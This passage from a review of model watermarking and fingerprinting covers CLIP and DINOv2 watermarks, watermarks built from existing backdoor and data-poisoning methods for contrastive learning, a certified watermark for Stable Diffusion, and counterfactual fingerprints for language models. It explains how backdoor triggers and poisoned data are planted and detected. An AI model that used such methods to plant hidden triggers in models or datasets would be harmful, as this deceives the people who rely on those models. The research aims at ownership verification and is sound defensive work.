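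To check a suspect model, the owner feeds it slightly noisy versions of each picture. The picture counts as a match if, on average, no more than five of the 32 bits are wrong. Random bits would pass about once in 18,000 readings. The owner needs to see the model's embeddings, so the check would not work on a service that returns only a product category.

The researchers tested watermarked versions of CLIP and DINOv2 by fine-tuning them on 18,175 product photographs and on FoodSeg103, a set of 7,118 pictures in which the model has to outline each food. DINOv2 still matched 87% of the triggers after learning to classify products and 75% after learning to outline food. Two older methods that identify a classifier by its natural responses kept no more than 2.1%. In the same comparison, unmarked CLIP and another, unmarked version of DINOv2 matched none.

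Chistyakova and Pautov calculate that at most one copy in a million should match fewer than 750 of the 1,000 pictures. An ordinary fine-tuning run brought DINOv2 down to that limit. The one-in-a-million figure is probably too optimistic for copies that learn a very different task, but 750 is well above the 600 matches that unmarked models should almost never exceed.

*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of how the owner of a picture collection can tell whether someone trained a model on it. The owner marks a small share of the pictures but has no control over training. The models are trained by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. It trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of one picture and, in some variants, different embeddings to different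 pictures. CLIP and DINOv2 come from this family of methods, but the networks in the study were all ResNet-18s, with about 11 million parameters.

They began with six existing kinds of backdoor. Two had no effect even on CIFAR-10 when the owner did not know the later task, so they tried the other four as watermarks, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes. For the test, the owner adds the secret pattern to a varied set of pictures and measures how much more alike their outputs become:

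$\Delta = S' - S$

$S'$ is the average similarity between the outputs for pictures with the pattern, and $S$ is the same average for pictures without it. The table gives $\Delta$ for embeddings under SimCLR, one of the four training methods. The value for unmarked models is the highest among three models trained on other data.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10: marked | CIFAR-10: unmarked | ImageNet100: marked | ImageNet100: unmarked |
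|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.157 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| CTRL | 0.315 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BLTO | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.217 | 0.119 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.545 | 0.051 | 0.283 | 0.047 |

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL worked on CIFAR-10 under most of the training methods but failed on ImageNet100 under all of them. This is the clearest case so far of misleading results from a small benchmark. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to the higher image resolution. SSL-Backdoor uses a patch of fixed size, which covers a good part of a 32-pixel image but only one forty-ninth of that share at 224 pixels. CTRL spreads a fixed faint pattern over the whole image, and they think it becomes too weak to learn at the higher resolution. A larger patch might work, so SSL-Backdoor's failure may be due more to the patch size than to the method itself.

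Both successful methods have limits. Noisy Alignment gave a strong signal on ImageNet100 but visibly altered the marked pictures, so someone cleaning the dataset might notice them. BLTO's changes were harder to see, but its scores for marked and unmarked models overlapped. The recommended threshold for BLTO on ImageNet100 is at least 0.10, and three of the 12 unmarked models scored above that. Neither method gave a reliable result when the suspect model returned only a final label. Twelve unmarked models are also too few to give a useful false-alarm rate, particularly because the recommended thresholds come from the same models.

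Their tests of later fine-tuning covered only models pretrained on CIFAR-10. In those tests, BLTO and Noisy Alignment remained detectable after the model learned a new task, while CTRL weakened.

### Image generators

A text-to-image model has no fixed list of answers either. Earlier watermarks for these models mostly rely on an odd word in the prompt to produce a special picture, and that word can make the prompt easy to spot. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) uses ordinary prompts such as "cat" and "dog", and the secret lies in how the picture is read.

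The reader is a frozen copy of the original generator. These models learn to remove noise from pictures, and they do it better when the accompanying text is right. For a picture $x$ and a label $y$, let $E(x,y)$ be the average squared error in predicting the noise. The copy can then work as a classifier:

$p(y \mid x) = \dfrac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{\sum_{\hat{y}} e^{-E(x,\hat{y})}}$

The owner trains the marked model to generate pictures that look normal to people but that a private classifier mislabels. The classifier serves as the key, because verification fails with a different one.

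During embedding, the owner also adds random noise to the weights, so that the watermark has to work on models with similar weights. Gan and colleagues did something comparable for classifiers by searching for the similar model on which the watermark worked worst. Qi and colleagues first fine-tune the model briefly to see which layers change most, then give those layers more noise. This lets them prove that the watermark remains detectable after any change to the weights below a certain size. Verification succeeded in 100% of cases when the noise was adapted to each layer, compared with 81% when every layer got the same amount.

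The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose image-generating network has about 860 million parameters. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four datasets, the detection rate was still at least 98.7% at a threshold set for one false alarm in a million. The rate for an earlier method, WatermarkDM, fell to zero on all four datasets, but SleeperMark, also an earlier method, stayed above 98%. The new method's main advantages over SleeperMark are therefore its proof and its use of ordinary prompts. Image quality declined slightly, with the score rising from 25.2 to 25.9 on a scale where lower is better.

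Like the watermark of Uchida and colleagues, this method requires the verifier to have the suspect model's weights. The main tests use the original Stable Diffusion as the reference for false alarms, so the one-in-a-million rate is better evidence about chance differences between pictures than about how other developers' generators would score.

### Models already released

A watermark can't identify copies of a model made before the watermark was added. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* raises this objection and proposes a test that doesn't modify the model. The owner records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then searches for extra text that makes it switch to a particular answer it had given a low probability. Models derived from the original should make the same switch more often than independent ones.

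To select good questions, the method uses the log-odds of the target answer, $L = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is its probability. The margin is the smaller of two numbers:

$\Gamma = \min\{L_{\text{with text}},\; -L_{\text{without text}}\}$

A margin of 2 means the target's probability was at most 12% before the text was added and at least 88% afterwards. Across four families of language models, a randomly chosen derivative scored higher than a randomly chosen independent model 98.6% of the time, compared with 79% to 91% for three earlier methods.

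The objection is right about copies already in circulation, but it would matter more if watermarking required a new pretraining run. An owner who still has the weights can mark the next release, or the next customer's copy, with a few thousand training steps at most. Two customers' unmarked copies of the same model behave identically, so only an added mark can distinguish them. An added mark also lets the owner calculate the false-alarm rate from random choices, a guarantee that the test on unmodified models lacks. In that test, stronger added text also affected independent models more often, the same kind of transfer that raised the thresholds of some adversarial watermarks on ImageNet. Owners can combine the two approaches, using natural responses for models already in circulation and inserted fingerprints for later ones.

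### The sizes tested

| Study | Models | Material used for the mark | What the verifier must see | Unmarked models in the main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | language, 1 to 9 billion parameters | up to 24,576 prompts and responses | text answers | 14 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | language, 1 to 8 billion | 2,500 batches of French and other text | text answers | 3 |
| Chistyakova and Pautov | CLIP and DINOv2 | 1,000 photographs | embeddings | 2 |
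| Dai and colleagues | ResNet-18, about 11 million | a small share of the training pictures | embeddings or class probabilities | 12 per setting |
| Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4, about 860 million | prompts for two classes | weights | 1 |

These language models are hundreds of times larger than the ResNets that dominate research on classifiers. People use models of this size, especially on their own computers, but the largest models in service are much bigger. The biggest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the largest model in the table, and Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Image generators have grown too. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, has about 8 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as the network Qi and colleagues watermarked.

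Results from smaller models give little basis for predicting results from larger ones. With 8,192 fingerprints, close to half survived instruction tuning in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and more than 60% survived in the 8-billion-parameter one. But with 1,024 fingerprints, more survived in the smaller models.
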